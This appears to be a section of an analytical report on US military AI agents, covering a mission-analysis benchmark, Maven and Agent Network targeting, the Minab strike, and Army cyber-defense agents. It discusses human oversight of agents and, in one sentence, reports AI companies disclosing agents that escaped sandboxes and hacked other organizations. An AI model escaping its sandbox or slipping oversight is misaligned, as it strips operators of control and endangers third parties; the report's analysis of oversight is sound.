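All these tests start after someone has defined the problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can define it. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the sort a staff would receive, some of them incomplete or contradictory. A model reads the documents and writes a mission analysis brief of up to 3,000 words. The experts had listed in advance the conclusions a competent staff would need, as 1,257 pass-or-fail items, and briefs are scored on whether they reach those conclusions, not on style.

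Of the 20 models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, results were best on things that a document states outright:

| What the item required | Share passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion drawn from several facts | 49% |
| A judgment that no document states | 33% |

At least six in ten failures were omissions. In one scenario, the United States intervenes to protect civilians in Cuba, and a table in the documents lists the partner governments and what each has offered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". The sentence is accurate, and an officer checking its citations would find them correct. The staff would notice the missing names when they needed to contact those governments.

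The models were also poor at anticipating what the commander would need to know before deciding. They passed only 31 percent of items on this, compared with 72 percent of items about the limits on an operation. The average brief contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

The study has no human-written briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how bad this result is. A human staff might well score below 100 percent, possibly far below. A planning team takes a week or more to write a brief, so the researchers had the experts work on the grading list instead. Experts also don't fully agree on what belongs in a brief. Four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items and split evenly on 26. Another language model graded the full test, and it agreed with the planners' majority 78 percent of the time.

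The test also gave each model everything in a single prompt. An agent that reread the documents and revised its brief might do better. The word limit also lowered the models' scores, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher when it could write more. But the basic finding is plausible, and it doesn't favor its sponsor, Scale AI, which employs most of the lead authors and sells planning agents to the military.

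### Thunderforge and Next Generation Command and Control

Those agents are part of Thunderforge, a program of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril providing its Lattice software and Microsoft its language models. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in those regions. Thunderforge works at a much higher level than COA-GPT or DASH. Its stated purposes include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theater (Defense One, 2025). Targeting tools, such as the one described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026), do a different job.

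*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, reports that Thunderforge was in use at both commands by October 2026. It also reports that agents now take hours to build a simulation scenario that used to take specialists weeks to code, and that planning teams using AI finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality.

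That last result deserves some caution because the item credits it to "a leading defense research organization" without naming one, and because the figure is the main selling point of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored download. It is still plausible, partly because it is modest. If a mission analysis takes a team seven days, a 36 percent saving leaves about four and a half. A model can write a brief in minutes, so people presumably spend most of the remaining time reading, arguing and filling in what the model left out. That would fit both the MA-Bench results and the claim that quality held up. It also suggests that "days to seconds" describes how long the software takes to write a draft, and that the time a staff needs to produce a plan falls much less.

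Scale AI could settle part of this by running Thunderforge through MA-Bench, whose rules allow multi-step systems. The published results cover only single-prompt models. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the company's new Pentagon deal, for sifting data and assisting decisions, is worth five times as much as a September 2025 agreement. It is unclear how much of that money, if any, goes to Thunderforge, or what Thunderforge's agents can change on the commands' networks. The agents are described only as supporting planning, which suggests level 2.

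Planning agents could run on the Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, which is meant to replace separate systems for maps, fires, logistics and intelligence with shared data and a set of applications. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth nearly $100 million to build a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin later began another with the 25th Infantry Division. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated the early Anduril prototype "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. Army officials later said they had dealt with the problems. Those controls matter more once agents work through users' accounts.

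### Are some plans too hard to compute?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), co-written by Vishal Sikka, founder of the AI company Vianai, argues that some tasks are beyond language models in principle. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt of *N* tokens, the computation at each step grows roughly as *N*² × *d*, where *d* is a fixed number that depends on the model's size. Some problems need computation that grows faster than that, for example as *n*³ or exponentially. When such a problem is large enough, the model can't do the necessary computation. It will still give an answer, but the answer will be unreliable. The paper extends the argument to agents, and to agents that check other agents' work, because checking can also take more computation than the model can do.

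A supply convoy that has to visit 20 units and return to its depot has about 1.2 quintillion possible routes. A model that immediately names one as the shortest has not compared them, and neither has a second model that looks at that route and agrees.

This claim seems right for a single step, but it is much weaker for an agent that can take many steps. Each new token adds another round of computation, so a model that writes out its intermediate results can do far more computation than one that answers at once. The limits are then practical, such as time, memory and accumulating error. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of a thousand steps is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported in January that researchers had pushed models past some of their computational limits, but that the methods increasingly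 looked like short-term fixes.

Tools weaken the argument further, because the limit applies to the language model and not to the conventional programs an agent can use. Ordinary routing software can find the shortest route through 20 stops, and prove that it is the shortest, in seconds. The agent only has to recognize the problem, pass the right data to the software and read the result.

Checking a plan can help too, but how much depends on what is being checked. A program can easily verify that a convoy has enough fuel for a given route, but verifying that no better plan exists can be as hard as finding the best plan. For large problems with many units and an enemy who reacts, neither an agent nor a simulator can do it. Human staffs can't either, and they don't try to, because a commander needs a plan that is good enough and ready in time. Sikka's limit therefore doesn't show that planning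 agents can't work, since the same argument would rule out human planners.

A simulator also tests a plan only under the conditions someone has chosen. IFPV's plans looked better or worse depending on the opponent, and more computing power would not reveal a threat that the simulation leaves out.

The failures in MA-Bench don't look like the ones Sikka predicts. Models left out the names of partner governments, even though copying them from a table takes almost no computation. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues let five models use 10 to 100 times as many reasoning tokens, scores changed by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and didn't consistently improve. If a lack of computation caused these failures, the extra reasoning should have helped more.

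Omissions are also harder to fix with tools. A routing program can catch an impossible route, but no standard program can detect a forgotten political constraint. The model that graded MA-Bench found such gaps because experts had already listed what each brief should contain. A staff in a new crisis doesn't have that list, and a large part of the purpose of mission analysis is to write it.

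## Agent Network and Maven: agents in targeting

Targeting software helps a military staff decide what to strike, when and with which weapon, while planning tools such as Thunderforge help it decide how to fight. US forces already do much of their targeting work on one platform, the Maven Smart System, which they used heavily in the 2026 war on Iran. With Agent Network, the Department of War plans to add agents that scan for targets continuously and bring options to commanders. Officials say that a person makes every decision to strike, but there is a dispute over how much is left for that person to decide by the time the options arrive.

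### Agent Network

The department launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026, two weeks before the January strategy's deadline for a first demonstration. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir, the data company behind Maven, provides the command-and-control software. Lumbra, a newer company led by veterans and intelligence professionals, provides the orchestration layer.

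According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promises testing and oversight, but does not list the actions that need approval or describe the agents' permissions.

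The agents will probably run inside existing software. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes a plan to embed them in command-and-control systems such as Maven. Perez, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where a mobile target will be. Units are eventually supposed to draw agents from a common network instead of each building their own.

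Agent Network is best treated as still in development, although parts of the launch announcement read as if it already worked. CDAO describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and puts "initial targeting agents" into use within the first year, which could mean as late as mid-2027. It also mentions "tangible results" without naming any, and there seems to have been no public report since the announcement of a command using the targeting agents.

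In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. That remark fits GenAI.mil, with its half a million user-built agents, better than a small set of targeting agents that one office builds and tests. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that agents can do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but worried about a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

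### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

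The military had been collecting far more data than its analysts could look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The data also sat in separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

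Maven uses two main kinds of AI. Computer-vision models find and label objects in images. Language models, which run through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of those labels. Palantir's documentation also describes Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants equipped with their organization's data and tools. Maven therefore supported agents before the department announced Agent Network, though CSIS does not report what the assistants can change.

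One Maven feature, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, does seem to act on its own. It helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and Palantir describes it as "auto-disseminating" releasable products to partner networks. If nobody approves each release, the feature has operational access. However, Palantir mentions a language model only in connection with the feature's library of disclosure policy.

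Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. James Mazol told a conference that it had over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The department's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

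### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher on a desert road. The table shows how that sighting would move through Maven, based on CSIS's account of the department's public demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it | Nothing |
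| Validation | Shows the label alongside data from other sensors | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Choice of target | Displays the detections on a map | Selects the truck |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares them and picks one |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assessment | Shows video of the result | Judges whether the strike worked |

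A person acts at five of the six steps, but all five actions happen in one program, and a few people could do them quickly. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said the same process used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Most of that copying was surely wasted effort, but it put the target in front of more people who might have noticed a mistake.

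The sequence leaves out the legal review and the estimate of civilian harm that US forces normally complete before a planned attack, and it does not show how senior the person ordering the strike must be.

On the five-level scale, ranking the weapons is level 2 and passing on an approved order is level 3. An agent running on Maven would therefore share a platform with the function used to order strikes. Its account's permissions would determine whether it could use that function.

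Agent Network would mainly change the early steps. In the demonstrations, a person picks the truck from the detections on the map. An agent that scanned all night might compare 200 detections, discard 197 as decoys, civilian vehicles or duplicates, and present the other three, each already matched to an aircraft. The commander would still choose among the three or reject them all. But the agent would have done most of the selecting in the ordinary sense, so the department's statement that the network does not "select" targets would be true only of the final choice.

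### Targeting in the war on Iran

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average, but planners had probably prepared many of those targets before the war, so it reflects their earlier work as well as the software's speed.

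Earlier exercises showed signs of the same effect. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The result is impressive even if the comparison is rough, but it measures only how much work a small team can do and doesn't show how often the team picks the wrong target.

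In mid-March, Stanley said that US forces were using Anthropic's products in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and CSIS cites press reports that they used Claude through Maven. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. These sources don't establish whether Claude summarized reports, proposed targets or did something else in any particular strike. The opening strikes came months before Agent Network launched, so they provide evidence about AI-supported targeting in general but little about agents that look for targets by themselves.

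Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on March 11 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams were working at once, so reviewers may have had longer than that for each target. If 50 people were reviewing at any given time, each target could have had over an hour of one person's attention, compared with about seven minutes if there were five. Neither Cooper nor Stanley gave the number of reviewers, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how carefully anyone checked.

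### The strike at Minab

One US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Davidovic cites a *New York Times* report of March 11 that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault, and an NBC News report that Democrats asked the Pentagon about the role of AI.

The causes are still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played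 in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. If a database still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed by displaying that entry correctly. A reviewer might then have seen several sources agree and approved the strike without knowing that they all relied on the same old record.

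The same mistake can happen without AI. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials blamed outdated maps and faulty databases. To find out whether AI made the error at Minab more likely, investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw, how old the images were, how long the review took and where the warnings went. If a person approved the strike, that approval failed to catch the mistake. The public evidence that AI caused the mistake is much weaker than the evidence for that failure.

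### Replacing Claude on classified networks

Few language models were available for this work because a vendor cannot simply connect its public service to a classified network. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on such networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Its model Claude powered Maven's language features into 2026. Under Secretary Emil Michael later called depending on one vendor a mistake.

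The contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons therefore affected a system in daily use. On February 27, the day before the war began, Hegseth barred the department's contractors from doing business with Anthropic and allowed six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put ChatGPT on classified networks. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Google and SpaceX, which now offers the Grok models, also reached agreements for classified use.

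The replacement took longer than Hegseth had ordered. In mid-March, Stanley expected it to take more than a month just to start. On September 10, after the six months had run out, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

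The department appears to have finished withdrawing Claude. On October 20, the Spanish news site Qué! reported in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that the Pentagon had withdrawn Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay. The last systems may have moved by the end of September, as Michael had planned, or in October.

The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the August ruling against the department concerned only one of them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, apparently under the other law.

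Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael may be right, but was defending the department's own decision and cited no test results. Speed is also a poor guide to whether a model omits an important detail from an intelligence report. Palantir says its software works with any vendor's model. That makes a replacement easier to install, but the new model may interpret the same reports differently. The department would need to retest the targeting functions after switching models, even if the user's screen looked the same.

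Adapting models to military data is also a problem. Mazol said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program for government-owned data centers that contractors would run.

### Initiative and interpretation

The officials' main assurance is that a person decides. Davidovic argues that this decision can lose most of its meaning when language-model agents have prepared the evidence. The argument concerns data fusion, which merges reports from many sensors and sources into a single picture. Engineers have to program goals into older fusion software in advance. With an agent, a commander can say during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent works out how to find that truck.

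That flexibility requires the agent to take the initiative in deciding what to check next, which sensor to use and when to ask a person. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has recorded that tree shade once changed the apparent color of one type of enemy vehicle. When it detects a similar vehicle under trees, it may accept a lower level of confidence or send another sensor, without consulting anyone.

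The agent also has to interpret what it finds. If radar shows a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera shows one at 38, the agent has to determine whether there are two vehicles or one that the sensors measured differently. It also breaks a broad command into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. Because the agent draws on its memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent had information the observer lacked or made a mistake.

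From this, Davidovic reaches a strong conclusion:

1. For human judgment to count, a person's reasoning must be part of the explanation of why a strike happened.
2. Why forces strike one target and not another depends largely on what data fusion and analysis have shown.
3. When agents do that work, the explanation lies mainly in what they chose to look for, keep and discard.
4. A person's approval at the end therefore does not meet the requirement, even if no strike could happen without it.

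Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge.

The commanders reply that they have always worked this way. No general watches every drone feed, and human analysts also decide what to leave out. Cukor's estimate adds to their argument, because people who no longer spend 97 percent of their time collecting data should have more time to think. CSIS similarly holds that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

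Both points have some force. Davidovic can answer the first by noting that a human analyst uses judgment and can be held responsible for it. The second depends on whether commanders use the time they save to consider each target more carefully or to strike more targets with fewer people. The exercise with 20 people in place of 2,000 and the pace of strikes in Iran suggest that at least a good part of the savings went into striking more targets.

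Davidovic considers two other defenses. The first is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that keeps changing its plan can end up too far from anything its designers intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks the volume of data would force them to use another AI system to monitor the agent, so they would be judging that system's reports rather than the evidence about the target.

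Davidovic writes that the language model would have to interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. This seems too strong, because it is true of written instructions to the model but not of a permission check in ordinary software. Such a check would prevent a strike that nobody had approved. It would not help with the prosecutor's problem, since it cannot restore a fact that the agent discarded before a person saw the case.

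The omissions in the MA-Bench briefs suggest that this problem is real. The models tested were not fusing sensor data, so the omission rate may differ in targeting, but omissions are the errors a final approver is least able to catch.

How far the argument applies to Maven depends on how people use it. In the demonstrated sequence, an analyst confirms the label and can look at the sensor data behind it, so human judgment still comes early. It would come much later if Agent Network's agents did the sorting and showed commanders only the results.

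Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating human control as the central safeguard. International negotiators are still working on texts that call for human judgment, and the Pentagon's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, requires it. Davidovic would add new kinds of testing, including tests of people and agents working together, and would build parts of the orchestration layer so that no language model interprets them.

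The department could also have Agent Network's software record every detection that an agent discards, and have analysts review a sample. They could do this before a strike that a staff had planned days ahead, but when options arrive within seconds and targets may move within minutes, they could usually do it only after the strike.

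## US Cyber Command and the Army's Task Force Lexington

The military has also started using agents to look for intruders on its computer networks. U.S. Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for military cyber operations, is spending its first dedicated AI money on pilot projects, and the best-documented pilot only flags threats. Army Cyber Command, which supplies some of U.S. Cyber Command's forces, has gone further. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for the jobs its own people do, and by August agents were searching the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN) every day. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says that all the agents' work has a human in the loop, but he also plans to relax the limits on agents as they improve.

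### The national strategy and the 2027 budget request

National policy on these agents is brief. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on March 6, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense and disruption. "Disruption" presumably includes attacks on adversaries' networks, since the strategy also calls for using the full range of offensive cyber operations. It does not define an agent or set rules on what one may do. The national cyber director had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that none seemed to have been released with it.

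Cyber Command is responsible for much of the military side of that promise. Its commander, Gen. Joshua Rudd, also directs the National Security Agency. Rudd (2026) described the command's structure to the Senate in April in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*. One subordinate command, the Department of War Cyber Defense Command, operates and defends the department's networks. Another, the Cyber National Mission Force, counters foreign hackers who threaten the country. The Army and the other services run their own headquarters under Cyber Command. Cyber Protection Teams join a network's usual defenders when they need help.

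Rudd said that these forces met their readiness standards but were too small for the threat. That shortage is a large part of the appeal of agents. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told the House that AI would automate work in "lower risk areas" and free specialists for harder jobs, but she did not list those areas (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026).

Cyber Command's first dedicated AI request was $5 million for fiscal 2026. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget* says the money was for data standards and pilot technologies, within a research budget of $1.3 billion. For 2027 the command asked for $138 million, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). It expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030, so 2027 and 2028 would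 account for more than 70 percent of the five-year total. This pattern could reflect a short building phase followed by cheaper upkeep, although forecasts for later years often change.

The 2,660 percent increase is less dramatic than it sounds. The command had set up an AI task force in 2024, before its budget had a line for AI, so the $5 million understates its existing work. Perez reported that the department plans to spend nearly $20.5 billion on cyberspace activities in 2027, and $138 million would be less than 1 percent of that.

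The 2027 request covers intelligence, offense, defense and shared foundations. On offense, the command wants to find targets and plan operations faster. On defense, it wants to analyze malware faster, including samples its teams collect while searching allies' networks. Agents appear by name only under shared foundations, alongside model training and work on making AI trustworthy. The command would also replicate its AI task force in its other components and give operators language models at several classification levels.

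Congress had not settled the request by mid-November. House appropriators released their defense bill in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). By August, three of the four House and Senate committees involved had marked up the administration's proposal (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). But the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress misses the October 1 start, agencies usually run on stopgap funding at about the previous year's level. For this program, that would mean roughly $5 million until a bill passes.

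### Pilots built to switch models

Cyber Command is using its 2026 funding to test commercial AI and build infrastructure that lets operators swap models. The department's break with Anthropic shows why the ability to swap is useful. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, said that operators should be able to use a model from any vendor, or even "an open-source made-in-China model".

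Using a Chinese model would be awkward under the White House strategy, which promises to frustrate the spread of foreign AI platforms that censor, surveil or mislead their users. Running the model on American hardware could keep data from its developer, but would not remove anything the developer had trained into it. If the model consistently missed one kind of intrusion, the flaw would be hard to detect because the model could perform normally on everything else.

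Novotny also said that the command would never unleash "a human-out-of-the-loop tool". The command was testing several degrees of human oversight, and his promise would still allow an agent that acts by itself while a person watches (level 4), because that person is on the loop. Ronzelle Green succeeded Novotny in September, according to *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command* (Graham, 2026), and will presumably decide how far those tests go.

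### Panoptic Junction

Rudd told the Senate that many of Cyber Command's pilot projects were already affecting operations. The best documented is Panoptic Junction, which Army Cyber Command developed. Cyber Command chose it in response to a Biden-era order to test AI for finding and fixing weaknesses in government networks.

DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* describes software that uses the department's database of system authorizations and intelligence on current threats to identify which risks matter most for one part of the network. The software then searches that part's event logs for signs of those risks and flags anything suspicious.

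Suppose a supply office's old file server has a remote-administration tool that, according to intelligence reports, a foreign group has been abusing. The software could prioritize odd uses of the tool in the server's logs, such as an administrator apparently connecting from a printer at 3 a.m. A conventional virus scanner might find nothing wrong, because the tool is legitimate. Security specialists call this kind of intrusion "living off the land", and the Chinese group Volt Typhoon used it to get into US critical infrastructure.

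The prototype detected 87 percent of malicious activity, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, said anything it missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behavior that could count as benign. That is somewhat reassuring, but defenders would still want to know about unsuccessful attacks, since the attackers may try again.

The detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A tool with an 87 percent detection rate would catch 87 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless events, analysts would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 8 percent of alerts would be real. Barrett said the pilot would work on reducing false alarms, so the prototype probably produced too many.

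Panoptic Junction reads and flags, which puts it at level 1. It seems to follow a fixed sequence, so it is closer to a monitoring program with AI components than to an agent that chooses its next step. It developed at an ordinary pace for military software. In November 2024, DefenseScoop reported its move from prototype to a 12-month pilot. Nine months later, Barrett was still describing an expansion into a 12-month "production pilot".

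### What Task Force Lexington has built

In the summer of 2025, Army Cyber Command had about a dozen AI projects at different stages. One was GHOSTCREW, a tool for red teams, which test the Army's defenses by attacking them. According to FedTech, it predicted attack routes and recommended responses, and its human users made the final decisions. The Army later added the advisory tools GuardianGPT and NimbusAI. In *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), Capt. Ryan Brown says that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many".

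The command's plans sped up in the spring of 2026. After an exercise with technology companies on using AI to secure Army networks, Eubank said that what the command had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today when it comes to AI and agentic AI", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The command set up Task Force Lexington the same month.

Eubank made the task force public in August. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), he says members of his command had visited experts on the West Coast and learned that the best approach was to have a small group work on it full time. The task force had 8 to 10 service members and civilians under a lieutenant colonel. In about 45 days, they created and trained agents that copied human workflows. They also build the agents' harnesses, or orchestration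 layer.

Each agent has the work role of a person in the cyber force. For example, a host analyst examines individual computers for signs of an intruder, and a data engineer makes logs searchable. An exploitation analyst normally studies how to get into a target's network, so the roles are not purely defensive. Anyone in the command can bring the task force an idea, and some requests are as simple as help writing situation reports.

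By August the command had an agentic red team and 17 "agentic mission elements". DefenseScoop reported that these elements and "cyber protection mission elements" searched the DODIN every day. In a human Cyber Protection Team, a mission element is a small group that works on one assignment, but Eubank did not say how many agents make up an agentic one. The 17 elements could be 17 copies of a host analyst or several dozen agents in different roles. It is also unclear whether the cyber protection elements consist of agents, people or both.

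In October, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the agents work in the Army's portion of the DODIN, so they probably do not search the whole network. The Army's portion would still be very large. The task force was also sharing its tools with the joint command that defends the department's networks, so their use could eventually spread well beyond the Army.

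Eubank said in October that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. He added that the task force had built the roles, was training the agents and had them operating in a sandbox. Some of the roles had reached the live network by then, but Eubank did not say that the whole team had worked there together.

A different Army task force will run Project Griffin, a closely related project on agents that respond to attacks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes another closely related effort, the Army's plans for agents that would hack adversaries.

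### From the sandbox to the live network

Eubank has described how an agent gets onto the network in several talks and interviews. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. The task force assigns the agent a work role and trains it against a job qualification record, the list of tasks that a person in that role must show they can do.
2. The agent carries out operations in a sandbox.
3. It moves to the Army's network and gets a mission there, with a person watching. The agents check in with a human team every day.
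4. When it makes a mistake, people show it the right way and retrain it before it goes on to the next task.
5. A governance board in Army Cyber Command decides whether the agent may do a given task unsupervised.

Eubank calls the agents "basic", apparently meaning that they have narrow limits, as a newly qualified operator would. He told the October conference that Lawrence covered, "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up." The command bases its guardrails on what people have learned about running, defending and attacking networks, and intends to reduce them step by step. It therefore plans to give agents operational access, provided that the board is satisfied.

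A gradual process like this is much better than giving a new agent broad permissions immediately. But the comparison with human trainees has limits. A language model may pass all 50 tasks on a checklist and then fail on a log in an unfamiliar format, whereas an analyst who passed them could probably handle a slightly different task. Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes, so 17 teams of agents built on one model could all overlook an intruder that one of 17 human teams might notice.

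AFCEA, the military communications association that hosted Eubank's August panel, quotes him in *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) as saying that a corrected agent "goes back in and retrains itself". This could mean that the task force adds a written correction to the agent's instructions, which a supervisor can read and later remove. It could also mean that it adjusts the model's internal parameters, which can change the agent's behavior on unrelated tasks in ways that nobody can determine just by reading them. The 45-day schedule would allow either, but after changing the parameters the task force should repeat all the agent's tests, including those it had already passed.

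The board also faces a statistical problem. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that performed 10,000 tasks a day would make about 100 mistakes. Substantial retraining would also make the earlier results weaker evidence of how the agent performs now. The board could reduce the problem by testing agents on thousands of simulated cases, but Eubank has not said how much evidence the board requires.

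He did say in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, especially after AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had escaped sandboxes and hacked other organizations. But his statement covers only a few months of closely supervised work, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave with fewer limits.

### In the loop or on the loop

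Eubank's statements about oversight seem to conflict. In August he said that agents searched the network every day and that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", as quoted by Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Taken literally, the October statement means a person approves every action before it happens, which seems too slow for a useful search. If an agent checks 10,000 computers and a person takes ten seconds to approve each check, the approvals alone take almost 28 hours.

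The statements are consistent if they describe different actions. An agent probably searches by itself within limits that people have set, while someone watches and the human team reviews its findings every day (a human "on the loop"). A person then decides how to respond to each finding, such as whether to disconnect a computer (a human "in the loop"). Eubank's most accurate description is probably the one AFCEA reported from the August panel, that people are "in and on the loop".

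On this reading, the hunting agents are at level 1 when they search and at level 2 when they recommend a response. They have no operational access, even though they work on a live network every day.

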